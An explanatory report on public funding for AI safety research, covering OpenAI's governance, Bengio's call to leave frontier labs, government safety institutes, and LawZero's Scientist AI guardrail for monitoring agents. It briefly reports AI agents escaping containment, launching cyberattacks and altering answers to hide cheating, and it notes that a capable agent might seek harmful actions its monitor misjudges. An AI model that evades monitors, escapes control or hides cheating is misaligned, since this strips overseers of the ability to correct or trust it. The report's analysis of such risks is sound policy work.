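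In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public mission as well as profit, and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the directors and held about a quarter of the shares.

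Bengio's labs would not need to seek investors, as OpenAI did, if governments provided enough money and kept providing it. If several governments contributed, no single one could cut off all the funding. But a lab whose budget fell behind the cost of frontier AI would still be tempted to seek investors. Its board could also find, as OpenAI's did, that it had little power over researchers whom a company would gladly hire.

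In the article, Bengio asked for governance that would prevent capture by commercial or national interests, but he did not discuss OpenAI's structure or say who could stop a lab from changing its mission. The attorneys general are a useful model because they could block the change at OpenAI and had no stake in the company. The umbrella organization could hold a similar veto.

### Research inside the companies, and Bengio's call to leave

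The case for working at a frontier company rests on access. Its researchers can study a model during training and change the training if they find a problem. Outsiders usually get the finished product, or a less advanced open model whose internals they can study. The company also has the computing power and experienced staff to run large experiments, and a method that works there can reach millions of users in the next release.

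Some jobs hardly exist outside AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character and written principles of Anthropic's model, Claude. Only Anthropic can train Claude on those principles, though outsiders can criticize them.

In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Bengio urged the researchers he had trained, and those who had trained on his work, to leave these companies. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and agreed that they had "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected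 each company's claim that it had to win because only it would use the technology morally. He asked readers to join groups that do not answer to shareholders, such as LawZero, the non-profit he had founded in 2025.

He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues. Coxon said they had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as they could. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied to the resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. By late November, Anthropic had become a public company and was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture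 clash* (Nolan, 2026).

Bengio's letter had drawn no widely reported reply from the companies' safety researchers by early December 2026. The obvious reply is that the race would continue if they left. A company that loses a careful researcher can hire someone less careful, which may make its next model more dangerous. This argument is strongest for people whose work changes what a company releases, and much weaker for those whose results the company ignores or whose main effect is to make a risky model look ready for sale. The number who leave also matters, because a company can easily replace one person but would have trouble assuring regulators and customers that its models were safe if most of its safety staff resigned together.

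What researchers can do after they leave also matters. Bengio's 2026 letter asked people to move although governments had not yet built the well-funded network he proposed in 2023, and he no longer expected sufficient regulation in time. Researchers who join an evaluator such as METR escape the pressure to ship products but still need companies to let them inspect models. Governments could reduce that dependence by requiring companies to give qualified outsiders access before release, and by paying for the computing power needed to use it.

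## What governments have funded since 2023

In April 2023, the UK government announced an AI task force with an initial £100 million. Bengio praised it in his Senate testimony that July, but the testimony can't explain the funding decision, which came first. The task force hired researchers to study the risks of frontier AI, and Bengio joined its external advisory board in September. In November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, and several other countries later set up institutes of their own.

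### Testing institutes and research grants

The UK government promised to keep the institute's yearly funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute has since said its funding is £66 million a year. Much of this pays for testing, for example of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The companies agreed voluntarily to let the institute test some models before release. This testing is closer to the measurement program that Amodei requested at the Senate hearing than to anything Bengio asked for.

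The institute also pays outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Canada joined as a partner (Government of Canada, 2025), and Bengio became one of the fund's expert advisers. Some of the money came from companies and charities, so governments paid less than the full £15 million.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. Bengio had wanted public research to protect human rights and democracy as well as prevent catastrophe, but the new mandate excluded much of the work on rights and democracy.

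Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Just over half, C$27 million, went to a research program run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that had supported work on deep learning when few others would. CIFAR gives grants to academics, so the program is a small version of the open university research in Bengio's second recommendation. The National Research Council carries out other projects that the government chooses.

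The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds projects too risky for ordinary grants. It set aside £59 million for a program called Safeguarded AI, which it had already designed when Bengio became the program's scientific director in August 2024. The program funds research, not tests of companies' AI models. Its researchers want to build a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI will act, such as an electricity grid, and of the limits the AI must respect. The AI would then have to prove that its plan is likely enough to stay within those limits, and a simpler program would check the proof. The guarantee would depend on how accurate the model of the grid is, but engineers can at least inspect that model.

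Congress, which had heard Bengio's request in person, provided up to $10 million in 2024 for a US institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Budgets in the table are converted at about $1.33 to the pound and 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. ARIA's money is assumed to be spent over four years.

| Program | Public budget | US dollars per year | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
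| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | $88 million | Testing, with some research |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | $20 million | Research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | Mostly research |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $10 million | Testing and standards |

The four programs together come to about $125 million a year, roughly 1% of Apollo's yearly average on the lower estimate and 0.1% of what parity would have cost on Russell's 2023 figure. The total leaves out university grants and other countries' budgets, but those would have to be about ninety times as large as the total to bring spending up to Apollo's level. None of the four programs paid for an independent lab to build defensive AI, which was the most unusual part of Bengio's plan.

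### LawZero

Bengio started such a lab himself, LawZero, which launched in Montreal in June 2025. Mila, the institute he had founded, helped set it up. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* put LawZero's first donations at $40 million, all from philanthropists. The Canadian business outlet The Logic reported US$30 million, which is about the same if Be Giant was counting in Canadian dollars. It also reported a later grant from the Gates Foundation.

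In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The Canadian government also said it would back the lab, though LawZero could not yet tell The Logic how much it was asking for. On 16 September, at a conference in Montreal, the two governments announced a commitment of up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026).

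Germany will pay half, about €100 million, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. The German digital ministry said Germany's share would support research and development at LawZero's new office in Berlin. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will also secure dedicated computing power in Canada through a partnership with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C.

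AFP did not report how long the funding would last, whether it depended on milestones or whether either government would have a role in running LawZero. The duration matters because the lab has to compete for staff and computing power. The full C$300 million would provide C$100 million a year over three years, but C$30 million a year over ten.

The money is for developing Scientist AI, a system that LawZero wants to understand the world well without having goals of its own. The idea developed from the "oracle" that Bengio described in 2023. One part would generate possible explanations for what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would first be used to check AI agents made by other developers. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was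 above a set threshold. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

A guardrail of this kind has to be extremely accurate because agents take so many actions. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of which would do serious harm. A guardrail that recognizes 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones would probably stop all ten, but it would also stop about 1,000 harmless ones. A higher threshold for blocking would interrupt the agent less often but miss more harmful actions. A capable agent might also look for harmful actions that the guardrail misjudges, in which case the guardrail's accuracy in ordinary tests would be a poor guide to how well it works against that agent.

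The guardrail also protects only those who install it. In Bengio's risk formula, it would mainly reduce PC, the chance that someone sets off a misaligned AI, because careful developers could use it to stop their own agents from doing harm. A criminal running a stolen model would leave it out. To raise PD, the chance that defenses hold against such a person, LawZero would have to use Scientist AI for other work, such as finding weaknesses in the power grid before an attacker does.

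### LawZero and the 2023 design

LawZero is a non-profit, as Bengio proposed, and it now depends mainly on public money. If the governments pay the full C$300 million, they will have given more than seven times as much as the first donors. According to Riehl, LawZero has said that it chose its legal form to protect itself from both market and government pressure. Being a non-profit means it has no investors, but does little to stop a government from threatening to withhold the next payment. Protection against that will depend more on the length of the contracts and the grounds for ending them.

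The two governments want things from LawZero besides safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". His German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, presented the project as an alternative to autonomous agents that might prove uncontrollable. Their declaration in February set up an alliance meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology and bring shared economic benefits. These aims are compatible with safety research as long as LawZero needs computing in Canada and researchers in Berlin anyway. They could conflict later, for instance if the lab's best option were to merge its work with a group in a third country.

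Two funding states are better than one because neither can redirect the whole budget alone. The coalition is still small compared with the group of democracies Bengio had in mind, and LawZero could lose half its public money if either country elected a government that opposed the project. Solomon said at the announcement that no country could take on such a project by itself, which suggests that more partners would be welcome.

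Governments have not funded the network of labs that Bengio called for. LawZero will have offices in two countries, but its Berlin office will work on the same system under the same management, so it is not a second lab. If Scientist AI has a basic flaw, both sites will have it. To avoid a single point of failure, a government would need to fund a rival to LawZero with a different approach. ARIA's program takes a different approach, but Bengio has helped to lead it too.

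Neither government has announced any classified work at LawZero, although such work was central to the 2023 plan. LawZero says it plans to build a guardrail product that companies and other users of AI can adopt. This makes outside scrutiny easier, but it also gives attackers a better chance to study the guardrail, the problem that led Bengio to ask for secrecy.

Companies may not want LawZero's guardrail. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that people in the industry said the race for AI supremacy might be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. A company that is afraid of falling behind has little reason to install a guardrail that slows its agents and sometimes blocks useful work. A week after the funding announcement, Bengio told the UN Security Council that frontier AI should be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on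 loss-of-control risk*). A regulator could then make an independent guardrail a condition of the license. Without such a rule, LawZero could succeed technically and still have little effect on the most dangerous systems.

Bengio's roles create a conflict of interest. He chairs the international review of AI risks, whose findings strengthen the case for funding work like LawZero's, and he leads LawZero, which received the largest award described here. The review has many authors and does not recommend policies, which limits the conflict. Governments could limit it further by asking researchers with no tie to LawZero or the review to judge LawZero's results before each payment.

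Bengio's influence is easier to see here than in the earlier programs, since LawZero is his own organization and was looking for federal money. But the ministers cited safety, shared values and sovereignty, and nothing in their explanations shows that his 2023 appeals persuaded them. By September 2026, AI agents had escaped their developers' control and researchers were leaving leading companies with public warnings. Either development could have influenced the governments as much as anything Bengio said in 2023.

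### How far the money goes

At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is about US$216 million. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned a combined $490 billion to $520 billion in capital spending that year, most of it on data centers and chips for AI. If LawZero spent its whole commitment in one year, that would be about 0.04% of the three companies' planned spending. Spread over five years, it would be less than 0.01% a year.

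This comparison overstates the gap Bengio had in mind, because much of the companies' equipment runs products for customers and Amazon's total includes warehouses. He asked for parity with spending on making AI more capable, so a narrower figure is fairer. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training. LawZero's entire commitment would have paid for about 16 days of that.

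Some safety research needs only a small budget. A university team can discover a weakness in a model for a few thousand dollars, and LawZero can save money by starting from models that other developers have released openly. LawZero's main product, a guardrail AI, is harder to build cheaply. When LawZero launched, Bengio told the Guardian that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. By that standard, LawZero has to keep up with companies that spend far more than it does.

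If an advanced AI chip costs roughly US$50,000, including its share of servers and networking, the full commitment would buy about 4,300 chips and leave nothing for salaries or electricity. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 chips in one data center in 2025. LawZero might need far fewer if judging an action takes less intelligence than planning it, just as checking a solved puzzle is easier than solving it. That may be true for simple actions, such as deleting a database, but it is more doubtful for a long series of steps that each look harmless. LawZero has not yet shown that its method can handle such a series.

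### Bengio's requests in 2025 and 2026

Bengio kept calling for public research while he built LawZero. In September 2025 he briefed the UN Security Council and called for much more AI safety research worldwide, under close government supervision, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. In 2023 he had been more specific, saying that governments should not manage the labs they paid for.

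In December 2025 Bengio published an essay on advanced AI as a global public good and a global risk. In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and countries tend to underfund such goods because each hopes that others will pay. Protection from rogue AI fits this description well. If Canada and Germany pay for a defense that works, France and Japan will be safer too, so they have a reason to contribute but are also tempted to let others pay.

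By autumn 2026, Bengio was asking for more urgent measures. He opened his September speech to the Security Council with recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. In his October letter urging researchers to leave frontier companies, he wrote that the world needed to slow down and that safety research had been "deprioritized". The letter did not repeat his 2023 request for spending parity.

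Bengio wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more" on top of the Canadian and German money, but he didn't specify how much would come from governments. If it raised US$5 billion, that would be about 23 times the present commitment. Spent over five years, it would come to $1 billion a year, still less than a tenth of Apollo's average annual spending on the lower estimate. But it would be enough to build a serious competitor to the smaller AI companies, while a few hundred million dollars would not.

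Bengio also told the researchers that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and "people like you". More funding can help with recruitment, since LawZero could offer better salaries and enough computing to make a move from a frontier company attractive. It can do less about the lack of time, because a researcher who joins the Berlin office in 2027 will start work four years after Bengio first asked the Senate for the money.
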